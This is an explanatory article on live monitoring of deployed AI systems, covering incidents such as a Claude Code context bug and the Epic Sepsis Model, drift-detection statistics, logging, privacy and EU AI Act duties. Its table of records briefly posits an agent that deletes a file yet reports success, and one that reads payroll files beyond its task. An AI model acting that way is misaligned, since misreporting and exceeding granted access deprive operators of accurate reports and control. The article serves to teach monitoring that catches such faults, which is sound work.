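# Live monitoring of AI systems by staff and users

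## What live monitoring is and who does it

Live monitoring of an AI system means collecting data while people use the system and analysing those data soon enough for someone to act. The system may be a model that predicts which hospital patients will fall ill, a chatbot, or an agent (a language model that takes actions through software tools). Software does much of the monitoring, alongside operators and users. Operators are the staff who run the system and have the authority to change or stop it. Users, who use the system but don't run it, are often the first to notice problems.

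Users were the first to notice a fault in Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, in the spring of 2026. Claude Code keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the session so that the model can use it later. On 26 March Anthropic released a change that should have deleted old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software deleted it again at every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained that it forgot things, repeated itself and picked odd tools. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change had passed human and automated code reviews, tests of individual pieces of code, tests of the whole product and everyday use by the company's own staff. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm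 the cause. They released a fix on 10 April, fifteen days after the fault began.

The fault was in the software around the model; the model itself had not changed. Anthropic credits the users who sent reports through the product's feedback command or posted examples that engineers could reproduce. Software could in principle have detected a sign of the fault too. Each deletion made the servers reprocess text that they would otherwise have kept in a cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some customers used up their allowances faster than expected. Cache misses are easy to count and are part of the telemetry, the records that a running system sends out about its inputs, outputs, actions and condition.

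### Testing, audit and the speed of monitoring

Engineers choose test inputs before release, and testing ends when the product ships. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring as a way to extend testing while the system is in use, because no set of tests covers every situation a system will meet.

A periodic audit reviews past records at intervals, so it can be thorough but comes late. For example, the University of Michigan's hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, researchers reviewed about 38,500 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. They found that the model scored a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher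 than a randomly chosen patient without it 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported. The researchers published this in 2021, more than a year after the last of those stays.

In April 2020, three to four weeks after the first COVID-19 patient arrived, nurses at the same hospitals reported that the live model was raising too many alerts, and the university paused them. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later compared the number of alerts in the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the number in the third week after it. The number of patients had fallen by 35%, but the number of alerts per day had risen by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Some of the extra alerts may well have been right, because hospitals had cancelled elective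 operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average, but nurses still had to deal with them.

Live monitoring also varies in speed. Real-time monitoring checks each request or action as it happens, and sometimes holds it until the check is finished. Near-real-time monitoring reads the records seconds or minutes later. Batch analysis processes accumulated records on a schedule, such as every night. The boundaries between these categories are loose, and *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes only scheduled monitoring, real-time monitoring and hybrids of the two. The paper also warns against treating faster monitoring as more mature, since the right speed depends on how soon the evidence arrives, how much damage a failure does and how much the checking costs.

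A nightly batch check is fast enough for a sales forecast that goes wrong over several weeks, but it can be far too slow for an agent. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* explains that agents need faster monitoring because their own actions cause incidents directly. With a chatbot, a person usually still reads the answer and decides what to do with it.

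### The monitoring loop

At any speed the work goes round in a loop of six steps.

| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The system writes out its telemetry | Software, once engineers have built the recording in |
| Analyse | A program compares the records with a rule, a threshold or an earlier period | Software |
| Alert | A message goes to someone who can respond | Software; users too, when they complain |
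| Judge | Someone decides whether the problem is real, how bad it is and where it comes from | Mostly operators |
| Act | Someone or something blocks an output, retrains the model, restores an earlier version or pauses the system | Software for responses fixed in advance, operators for the rest |
| Check | Someone finds out whether the problem has gone | Operators, with software and users' reports |

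In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues divide the process slightly differently, starting one step earlier with the choice of what to measure, what to compare it with and where to set the threshold. People choose the measures mostly by hand, and software helps somewhat more with baselines and thresholds. Detection and alerting are largely automated. People then investigate by reading logs and examining subgroups of cases. The automated responses in the literature are mainly automatic retraining and guardrails, which are filters that block or mask forbidden output. Both usually carry out a preset action, whatever caused the fault. Their scheme doesn't include the last step in the table, checking, but they recommend that future work examine whether the action solved the original problem, how long recovery took and whether the fault came back.

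Users who submit a bad answer as feedback give operators an early warning, and also evidence that the operators might not otherwise be able to see. Anthropic restricts when its engineers may look at customers' conversations, especially those that customers have not submitted as feedback. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) gives this as one reason the company was slow to find a set of earlier faults.

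The process can also stall because nobody is responsible for the next step. Of the 94 sources in the 2026 review, 30 report unclear responsibilities, divided ownership or missing skills. The process worked for the sepsis alerts at Michigan because the nurses had somewhere to complain and the university could switch off the alerts, even though an outside company had built the model.

### Drift, ground truth and the measures of a monitor

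Data drift is a change in the distribution of the inputs that a model receives. This happened to the sepsis model when COVID-19 changed the mix of patients in the wards. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. For example, if thieves learn to imitate ordinary purchases, a bank's fraud model receives the same kinds of purchase as before, but more of them are fraudulent. Data drift changes P(X), the probability of a given input X, and concept drift changes P(Y|X), the probability that Y is the correct answer given that input. Either can occur without the other, so a model can start making errors on inputs that look familiar, or stay accurate when the mix of inputs changes.

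To know which of these has happened, an operator needs ground truth, the correct answer or real outcome against which to judge a prediction. Ground truth often arrives late, as when a lender has to wait months or years to find out whether a borrower repays. Sometimes acting on the prediction prevents the operator from ever getting it. If the lender refuses the loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Operators therefore watch for signals they can see immediately instead, such as a shift in the inputs or in the model's predictions, though a shift does not prove a loss of accuracy.

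Four further measures describe how good a monitor is. The sepsis model illustrates three of them, since it looks for sick patients much as a monitor looks for faults. The detection rate is the share of real problems that a monitor flags. At the threshold Michigan used, the model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis, according to Fierce Healthcare. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags, which was 17% for the sepsis model. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real problems, which was 12%, or about one alert in eight.

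A precision of 12% may look odd beside a false-positive rate of 17%. The explanation is that sepsis was rare: only 2,552 of the roughly 38,500 stays involved it. A third of those comes to about 840 correct flags, while 17% of the other 36,000 or so comes to about 6,100 false ones. In general, with detection rate d, false-positive rate f and a share p of cases that are real problems,

precision = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p)).

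If only one patient in a hundred had sepsis, the same detector would have a precision of about 2%. This matters for AI systems because a serious fault may affect fewer than one request in a hundred.

Detection delay is the time from the start of a problem to the first alert about it. On 5 August 2025, a bug at Anthropic began sending about 0.8% of requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which were set up for very long inputs. Some users complained of worse answers early that month, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from its usual feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. On 29 August, a routine change in how it spread traffic across servers caused many more requests to go to the wrong ones, reaching 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic released a fix on 4 September. The detection delay was a matter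 of days if a complaint counts as an alert before anyone acts on it, and about three weeks if it does not.

Anthropic's regular evaluations did not show the drop, partly because the model often recovered from a single mistake. The company announced more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems its customers use. The following spring, however, evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the faults in Claude Code.

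### From factory charts to agents

The basic method is about a century old. In 1924 Walter Shewhart, a physicist at the telephone manufacturer Western Electric, drew the first control chart. On such a chart, an inspector plots a measurement from the production line over time, with limits around its normal range, and looks for a cause when a point falls outside them. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page added a version that sums small deviations, so that gradual changes show up sooner. Engineers later applied the same statistics to predictive models, and a 2025 review by Naveed and colleagues lists Page's cumulative sum among the methods for finding data drift. The studies in that review begin in 2009 and become frequent from 2019. Chatbots then introduced free text, which often has no single correct answer to compare it with. Agents also take actions, and Srikumar and Nguyen report that the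 share of agents' tools that edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

### What gets attention and what does not

Two reviews by Naveed and colleagues at Monash and Deakin universities in Australia give the broadest picture of the field. Both are multivocal, meaning they include grey literature, such as preprints, blogs and tool documentation, as well as academic papers. The 2025 review covers 136 studies and excludes large language models. The 2026 review covers 94 sources, all linked to real deployment, and includes language models and agents.

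In 2025, predictive performance and data drift are among the most common subjects of monitoring. Data drift accounts for 18% of the subjects in the academic studies and 26% in the grey sources. Among ethical concerns, fairness gets moderate attention, while only a few academic studies cover privacy. One of 136 studies covers business value and user engagement. By 2026, the most common subjects are operational performance (speed, errors, cost), drift in the inputs, and safety. Few sources cover whether a model's reasoning fits its goal, or whether a system that looks up documents before answering has found the right ones.

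The 2025 review by Naveed and colleagues lists more than a dozen studies that monitor concept drift, while the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues finds two. Part of the gap must come from how the reviews selected their sources. Another part probably comes from how they define concept drift, because the earlier review counts methods that only compare distributions and need no ground truth. These methods cannot show that the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed. On the stricter count, concept drift is the kind of drift that does the most to make a model wrong and that the fewest people monitor in live systems.

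The 2026 review also splits a system into five layers: data preparation, the model's predictions, an agent's steps, the computers that run the system, and the application people use. None of the 94 sources covers all five, and only eight cover four. These gaps make the causes of faults hard to find. In Claude Code, for example, the fault appeared in the model's answers but was in the application's code. Tracing a fault to its origin is the difficulty mentioned most often, by 31 sources.

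These counts cover only what people publish, and companies may monitor much that they never write about. Of the 94 sources, 39 are the websites of monitoring tools, most of which describe what the tool can do without testing it. Of the 78 sources that present a method or a tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine report results from a live system. The evidence is weakest for generative AI, where 33 of 50 sources are tool websites. In three workshops and a literature review from 2025, NIST (2026), the US standards institute, found repeated calls for more guidance on how to monitor AI systems after release.

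## Deciding what to record and how often to read it

Engineers decide which records to keep, whether to keep all of them or a sample, and how soon a program reads them. They have to make most of these choices before anything goes wrong, because operators can investigate only what the system recorded. A fuller record reveals more faults, but it costs more to store and exposes more of what users and staff typed.

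### Records for each kind of system

A predictive model usually takes in a row of data and returns a number or a category, so its records are short. A chatbot's records contain free text, often including documents that the software looked up and gave to the model before it answered. An agent's main record is the trace, which lists the messages, tool calls and tool results of one session in order. For each record, the table gives a failure that operators would probably miss without it.

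| System | Record | A failure that operators would miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive model | Inputs, as the model received them | A supplier switches from kilograms to grams, and every parcel looks a thousand times heavier |
| Predictive model | Version | Errors rise only among customers whom the newest version serves |
| Predictive model | Prediction | The share of applicants refused a loan doubles overnight |
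| Predictive model | Later outcome | Borrowers with the same incomes as before start to default more often |
| Chatbot | Prompt | Users ask for medical advice from a chatbot meant for travel bookings |
| Chatbot | Retrieved documents | The chatbot faithfully repeats a refund policy that expired last year |
| Chatbot | Output | The chatbot promises a discount that doesn't exist |
| Chatbot | Feedback | Answers read well but don't solve the user's problem |
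| Agent | Full trace | The agent deletes a file halfway through, and its last message reports success |
| Agent | Permissions | The agent reads payroll files that its task never required |
| Agent | Network logs | A script that the agent wrote sends data to an outside address |

Network logs matter because a trace contains only what the agent's software writes into it. If the agent runs a script, the trace may show only that the script finished, while the network log shows which addresses the script contacted.

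The recorded version has to cover the application as well as the model. The Claude Code fault came from the application, so a log of model versions alone would have shown nothing unusual. Each record also needs a time and an identifier that it shares with related records, so that an operator who receives a complaint can find the session behind it.

### Time windows and late outcomes in Amazon's design

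Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor is a service for watching predictive models that run on Amazon's cloud, AWS. It is a useful example because its engineers published the design. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2021), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, describe a process that runs every hour:

1. When a request reaches the model, software writes the input and the output to disk as a line of text. It ignores the steps in between, so customers don't have to change the model's code.
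2. A background program copies these lines to long-term storage, with one folder for each hour.
3. After the hour ends, a job compares that hour's records with a baseline, usually the training data. Each job first waits for a random time of up to 20 minutes, so that all the customers' jobs don't start at once.
4. If a figure has crossed its limit, the job reports this to a separate service, which can alert an operator.

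Nigenda and colleagues give the example of a lender that made age optional on its application form. The model's training data had always included age, and the monitor flagged the missing values. Recording the data changed the servers' processor and memory use by less than 1%.

This is batch analysis, although the paper calls it real-time detection. The program reads a record from 10:01 some time between 11:00 and 11:20, up to 79 minutes later, and the job then needs time to run. A fault that starts at 10:50 may take even longer to show up, because it affects only about a sixth of that hour's records, which may be too few to push the hourly figure past its limit.

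A streaming monitor instead updates its figures as each record arrives. It still needs a time window, because an error rate has to cover some period. A fixed window starts again from zero every minute or every hour, while a sliding window always covers the most recent minute or hour. Short windows show changes sooner but are noisier. Suppose a system handles 100 requests a minute and 1% of them fail. That is one failure a minute on average, but about one minute in four will have two or more by chance, so a doubling of the failure rate is hard to detect from a single minute. Over an hour, the expected number is 60, give or take about 8, so a doubling to 120 would be unmistakable.

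Some measurements suit continuous reading. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI Announces new observability capability For Inference Endpoints* (2026) describes a newer service that tracks speed in real time, including queue length and the wait before the first piece of an answer. These figures describe the servers and need no ground truth. AWS claims that customers can use the service to find and fix faults in minutes rather than hours.

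Measuring accuracy requires ground truth, which may arrive days after the prediction, so the monitor has to match the two. The customer's software attaches an identifier to each request, and Model Monitor saves it with the prediction. When the outcome is known, the customer uploads it under the same identifier, and a separate job joins the pair before the analysis begins. According to AWS's *Ingest Ground Truth labels and merge them with predictions*, the customer files each outcome under the hour it arrived, which may differ from the hour of the prediction. The customer can also shift the period that the job covers, for example to predictions from three days ago, so that it includes only cases with known outcomes. In that example, the accuracy figure is three days old however often the job runs.

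Operators should also count the predictions that have no outcome yet. A borrower can default in the first year, but a lender learns that a loan was repaid in full only when the loan ends. Early outcomes therefore make a group of loans look worse than it is.

AWS's *Model Monitor FAQs* explains that the software stops recording when the server's disk is nearly full, so that recording doesn't disrupt requests, and advises customers to keep disk use below 75%. Records may therefore be missing from the hours when the servers are having problems, and an operator can find the gap only by comparing the number of records with the number of requests. If several programs work in a chain, Model Monitor records only the chain's input and output, so the records don't show which program failed. AWS closed the service to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features, though existing customers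 can keep using it.

### Full logs and samples

How many sessions does someone have to read to find a rare failure? If a failure occurs in a share q of sessions, independently of one another, the chance of seeing at least one in n sessions is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, a team has to check about 3/q sessions, where q is the fraction of sessions in which the failure occurs. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions, that is about 30,000 sessions. A service with 2 million sessions a day handles that many in about 22 minutes. A 1% sample of its traffic contains 20,000 sessions a day, so collecting 30,000 takes a day and a half.

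An operator needs far more sessions to estimate the failure's rate to within about 20% either way. This takes roughly 100 examples, or about a million sessions, which the operator can collect in half a day from full traffic or in 50 days from a 1% sample.

Large, common changes can be detected with far fewer records. Nigenda and colleagues tested a bias alarm on census data with a gap of about 20 percentage points between two groups. They ran it 100 times at each sample size. With about 200 records, the alarm was right more than 80% of the time when the gap was far outside or well within the permitted range, and slightly less often when it was near the limit. With about 2,000 records, it was almost always right.

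The formula also holds only if the reader, whether a person or a program, recognises the failure on sight. If the reader notices only half of the failures, the 30,000 sessions become 60,000. Even when Anthropic's server fault of August 2025 was misdirecting only 0.8% of requests, a random sample of about 370 would have had a 95% chance of including one of them. But it would have been hard to recognise, because a slightly worse answer looks much like an ordinary one. A log of which type of server handled each request takes up very little space and would have let someone count the misdirected requests without reading any answers.

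Samples should consist of whole sessions. If software keeps each request with a probability of 1%, it will keep both requests of a two-request attack only once in 10,000 times, and it will almost never keep a long agent session intact. Choosing sessions at random, or choosing users and keeping all their sessions, avoids this. Any sample will still leave the operator without records of some sessions that users complain about, and a 1% sample will omit 99% of them.

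A sensible compromise is to keep short fields such as time, version, server and error code for every session, and to keep the full text only for a random sample and for every session that ends in an error or a complaint. The random sample is necessary because staff can't tell from complaints alone how common a fault is among people who don't complain.

Summaries can also replace some of the raw records. Model Monitor uses sketches, which are small summaries that a program updates with each new record. To track an average, a sketch stores only the number of values so far and their sum, and the program can add up the sketches from different servers or hours. A median has to be approximated. By the formulas that Nigenda and colleagues cite, a sketch needs on the order of 100 stored values to place the median within one percentage point, while a random sample needs 10,000. But a sketch provides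 only the statistics that its designer chose in advance, so staff who have only the average age of customers can't tell from it that everyone over 70 has disappeared from the data.

### What cost and privacy remove from view

Storage is the most obvious cost. If an agent's trace takes up one megabyte, 2 million sessions a day produce 2 terabytes of traces daily, or about 365 terabytes over six months. A 1% sample would take up less than 4 terabytes over the same period. Having people or reviewer models read the traces usually costs more than storing them. Reviewer models are AI models that read another model's outputs or traces and flag problems.

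Logs are also hard to collect when a system runs on many machines. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring. Delays between machines make it impossible to record the state of every agent at the same instant, so operators may have to work out afterwards which agent acted first.

Privacy limits what operators may keep and who may read it. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and relationships, and a log of those conversations can harm them if it leaks or the wrong employee opens it. Operators can use software to redact names, card numbers and similar details before storing the text, but redaction can hide faults. If a chatbot shows one customer another customer's address and the software replaces both addresses with the same placeholder, the log no longer shows the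 leak. Giving each person a consistent code preserves the difference, but it also lets a reader link all of that person's sessions. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details of an agent's activity could help outsiders identify its user even when the identifier reveals nothing. They also cite a study of chatbot conversations in which automatic detectors of personal information mostly missed sensitive content such as sexual storytelling.

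Another remedy is to show staff only summaries of many conversations, as Anthropic does with a tool called Clio. This protects individuals better, but the summaries lose detail, and Rao and colleagues note that Clio can't establish for certain what a user intended.

Staff have privacy interests of their own. The trace of a company's internal agent is also a minute-by-minute record of what an employee asked for. Participants in the NIST workshops said that employees sometimes use AI services through personal accounts, where the employer sees nothing. Intrusive logging of approved tools could well push more of them to do so.

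Some business customers go further and sign zero-retention contracts, in which the model's provider agrees not to keep their prompts and outputs after returning the answer. The provider can still check each request as it passes through, but if it learns of a new kind of attack, it can't search past conversations for earlier cases. A customer that keeps its own log has to do that search itself. Short retention periods cause a similar problem for predictive models. If a lender deletes a borrower's inputs after 30 days and the borrower defaults a year later, the lender can't compare the default with those inputs.

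### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes many systems that screen job applicants or assess people's credit as high-risk. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and support monitoring after release, but they don't have to include the full text of every session. The article sets a minimum list only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The list includes the start and end of each use, the database searched, the inputs that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

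Article 26(6) requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system in their work, to keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A lender needs far longer than six months to learn whether most borrowers repay. Neither provision specifies how often anyone must read the logs.

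These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

### What practitioners do

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 people at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Participants described real incidents and how they had investigated them. In six of the seven sessions, they said their teams tracked summaries of the model's predictions, such as the share of positive results. Teams in five sessions tracked the inputs as the model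 received them, and teams in four tracked the eventual outcomes. The researchers relied on these accounts and did not inspect dashboards or incident tickets.

Teams in two sessions described a way to observe outcomes that the system's own decisions would otherwise hide. They let the model make predictions for a small share of cases but didn't act on them, and then watched what happened. A lender could use this method to learn whether applicants it would normally refuse repay their loans. Teams in two other sessions said that regulation or business risk ruled the method out.

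Gaps between teams caused some of the longest delays. One team took a few months to notice that a filter was discarding a quarter of its data, because it checked the source data but the filter acted at a later step. Another team spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in how data entered the system. That team kept a record of versions, but no software compared the dates of changes with the dates of shifts in the data. Automating that comparison would take little work, since the records already exist.

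*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 91 practitioners in 11 countries, recruited through social media, direct messages and a paid survey site. Of these, 77% monitor their live systems: 47% mainly with automated tools, 19% by hand, 9% through user feedback and 2% with a mixture. The true share is probably lower, because people who monitor are more likely to answer a survey about monitoring. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which Naveed and colleagues cite, found that most live models had no monitoring.

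Missing ground truth and other data problems made up only 8% of the difficulties in the survey, compared with 40% for extra work and cost and 31% for setting up the tools. Only about a third of participants answered that question, so these figures come from about 30 people. Rao and colleagues give missing ground truth more weight, listing it as a separate barrier. Teams still struggling to install a monitor may not have run into missing ground truth yet.

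Rao and colleagues leave open how often to read the records, and one workshop participant asked whether "continuous" really means continuous. Judging by the survey, the reading interval seldom seems to delay teams. Only 16% of participants said they usually find and fix a problem in less than a day, while 44% need one or two days and about 40% need three days or more. The survey didn't separate finding from fixing, but a team that takes three days would save little more than an hour by replacing hourly checks with continuous ones. It would gain more from records that show where a fault began, unless its system can do serious damage within an hour.

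## Detecting that the data or the model has changed

To detect a change, a program compares a batch of recent records, called the live window, with a reference batch from an earlier time when the system worked well. Engineers often use the training data or records from the first weeks after release as the reference. If a retailer compares December's orders with the average for the year, the program will raise an alarm every Christmas, but comparing them with the previous December's orders probably won't. If the reference is always the previous month, a slow change can continue for years without an alarm, because no month differs much from the one before.

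### Three ways to compare a live window with a reference

The population stability index (PSI) is common in credit scoring. Engineers divide a column, such as applicants' ages, into bins and compare the share of records in each. If eᵢ is the reference share of bin i and aᵢ is the live share,

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / eᵢ).

Suppose a lender sorts applicants into three age groups, with reference shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the live shares are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the youngest group adds −0.1 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 to the PSI, the middle group adds nothing and the oldest adds 0.1 × ln(1.5) = 0.041, for a total of 0.063. If the live shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the PSI is 0.241. The change in shares is twice as large as in the first case, but the PSI is nearly four times as high.

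PSI misses changes inside a bin. If the oldest group is "over 60", a shift from 65-year-olds to 90-year-olds leaves the index at zero. PSI also ignores the order of the bins, so a shift to the next age group can count as much as a shift to the most distant one. An empty bin makes the index infinite. Software usually avoids this by replacing the zero share with a small one, and the size chosen can determine whether the alarm goes off.

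The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. For every value x, it compares F(x), the share of records at or below x, in the two windows and takes the largest gap:

D = maximum over x of |F_live(x) − F_ref(x)|.

If 20% of past applicants were under 30 and 35% of this week's are, D is at least 0.15. The test converts D into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both windows came from the same distribution. With n live records and a much larger reference, a p-value of 5% corresponds to a D of about 1.36/√n, which is 0.136 for 100 records and 0.0136 for 10,000. The test would therefore flag the change in applicants' ages with only 100 records, but a busy service will also get alarms about changes too small to matter.

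The KS test also applies to only one column at a time. If ages and incomes each keep their old distribution but the high incomes now belong to the young applicants, the test does not detect the change, even though the training data may have included few such people.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare all the columns at once. It uses a kernel, a function that gives a similarity near 1 for two records that are close together and near 0 for two that are far apart:

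k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ)

MMD² = (average k within the reference) + (average k within the live window) − 2 × (average k between the two).

If nothing has changed, live records resemble reference records as much as they resemble each other, and the terms in MMD roughly cancel. To judge whether an MMD value is larger than chance would produce, the program pools all the records, splits them at random into two groups hundreds of times, and counts how often a random split gives a value at least as large. Because MMD compares every pair of records, doubling the number of records roughly quadruples the computation. The result depends on σ, which sets how close two records must be to count as similar. Noise in the other columns can also hide a change in a single column.

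All three methods miss pure concept drift when they run on a model's inputs. Running them on a fraud model's predictions doesn't help when thieves imitate ordinary purchases, because the predictions don't change either.

### The customary cut-offs for PSI

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change, and above 0.25 a large one. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI*, a guide for small medical AI companies, suggests an alert above 0.25. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, uses 0.2 and calls it the standard industry setting. The lender's second change, with a PSI of 0.241, would raise an alarm at Singh's threshold but not at the guide's, even though the oldest group's share has doubled.

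A fixed cut-off also doesn't adjust for the number of records. When nothing has changed, chance produces an average PSI of about (B − 1)/n, where B is the number of bins and n is the number of live records, provided the reference sample is much larger. With 10 bins, that is 0.18 for 50 records and 0.0018 for 5,000. So a PSI of 0.1 could be noise at a small clinic but strong evidence of a change at a large bank.

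Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring on a public table of about 30,000 people from a US census, with 14 columns and no real change in the data. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100, about 12 with 150, fewer than two with 200 and none with 300. The formula gives an average PSI of only 0.09 for 100 records, so it can't by itself explain alarms on 29 days. Some of them probably came from nearly empty bins and from having 14 columns that could each set off an alarm.

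Engineers can set a better cut-off from their own past data. They calculate the PSI between pairs of ordinary weeks, using the same bins and window size as the live monitor, and choose a value that those pairs rarely exceed.

### Early tests on images and a hospital's X-rays

The best-known comparison of these methods is *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018). It tested each method on between 10 and 10,000 images from two standard collections of small images, altered in ways that ranged from faint noise to the removal of a whole category. Most methods first reduced each image to a short list of numbers. The most successful method used the image classifier's own probabilities for each category as that list, and ran a KS test on each probability. It detected 47% of the changes with 100 images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000.

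Large changes were much easier to detect than small ones. The best method detected 54% of the large changes with 20 images but needed 10,000 to detect the same share of the small ones. It also flagged a difference between the training and test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers had treated as randomly divided. The sixes slanted differently in the two parts, but this did not harm the classifier's performance. Rabanser and colleagues ran each test once on a fixed batch and left continuous data and text to future work.

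*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) applied similar methods to 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020. An MMD test that combined features of the images with the classifier's outputs detected a real change, the arrival of COVID-19, after a delay. The classifier's AUROC, the measure on which the Epic Sepsis Model had scored 63%, stayed fairly stable. That doesn't show that the classifier coped well with COVID-19 itself, because the diagnoses treated as correct covered 14 types of finding and were extracted by software from radiologists' reports.

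Kore and colleagues also changed the mix of patients artificially. With 4,000 images in each window, the test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only at 30%. Detecting an increase in male patients took 4,000 images and a 40% increase, and with 500 images the result never reached the 5% significance level. The dataset contains about 131 usable images a day, so collecting 4,000 would take a month. A small hospital would have to wait much longer or miss all but the largest changes.

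### False alarms from repeated tests

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If a monitor runs one every hour and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.71.

Testing each of 14 columns separately means 336 tests a day and about 17 false alarms. Staff who receive that many alarms will soon stop reading them.

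The simplest way to limit false alarms from repeated tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 24 hourly tests, each test uses a level of about 0.2%, and the chance of any false alarm in a day is at most 5%. That still allows a false alarm about every 20 days, and at this stricter level a KS test needs nearly twice as many records to detect the same gap between distributions.

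Singh concludes that the correction substantially reduces false alarms, but the paper's full results show the same number with and without it. The paper also gives 0.05 divided by 14 columns as 0.007, when it is 0.0036. Fourteen independent, uncorrected tests would raise an alarm on about half of all days, yet the supposedly uncorrected KS test averaged less than one alarm in 30 days. The software may have applied a correction in both cases, so the study doesn't show what the correction achieves.

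Many monitors recalculate a single figure as records accumulate, such as the error rate since release. Successive tests of that figure overlap, so the 71% doesn't apply to them, but false alarms still build up. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrated this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, using simulated data whose true average they knew. An ordinary lower confidence limit, set to be wrong 10% of the time, was wrong that often when they checked it once. When they rechecked it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%. Dividing the 10% among an endless series of tests controlled the false alarms, but made the limits looser than those of a method designed for continuous checking.

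### CUSUM charts

Page's cumulative sum, now usually called CUSUM, suits continuous reading. It adds up how far each new figure exceeds its normal level, minus an allowance for ordinary variation, and never lets the total fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k).

Here xₜ is the latest figure, μ is the normal level and k is the allowance. The chart raises an alarm when S passes a limit h.

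A model's daily error rate might normally be 5% and vary by about one percentage point from day to day, as it would with around 475 known outcomes a day. Engineers who want to detect a rise of one point usually set k to half of that, 0.5, and might choose h = 4. Each day the program subtracts 5.5 from the error rate and adds the result to the running total.

| Day | Error rate (%) | Error rate − 5.5 | Running total S |
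|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.7 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 6.1 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 6.6 | +1.1 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 5.9 | +0.4 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 6.8 | +1.3 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 6.3 | +0.8 | 4.2 (alarm) |

A Shewhart chart with its usual limit, three points above normal, would not have raised an alarm, because no day reached 8%. If the daily figures roughly follow a bell curve, this CUSUM takes about eight days on average to detect a lasting rise of one point, compared with about 44 days for the Shewhart chart. It raises a false alarm about once every 11 months. Lowering its alarm threshold, h, would detect the rise sooner but cause more frequent false alarms.

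Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used CUSUM charts to monitor two commercial programs that look for abnormalities in chest X-rays. For each type of abnormality, they first estimated how likely the program was to report it in a patient of a given age and sex, so that a run of older patients should not set off an alarm by itself. They then used one chart to detect a doubling of the odds of a positive report and another to detect a halving. To set the limits, they simulated 5,000 series without any change and chose values that about 5% of them crossed. The charts need no ground truth, but they show only that a program reports a finding more or less often than before, and the reports could still be right.

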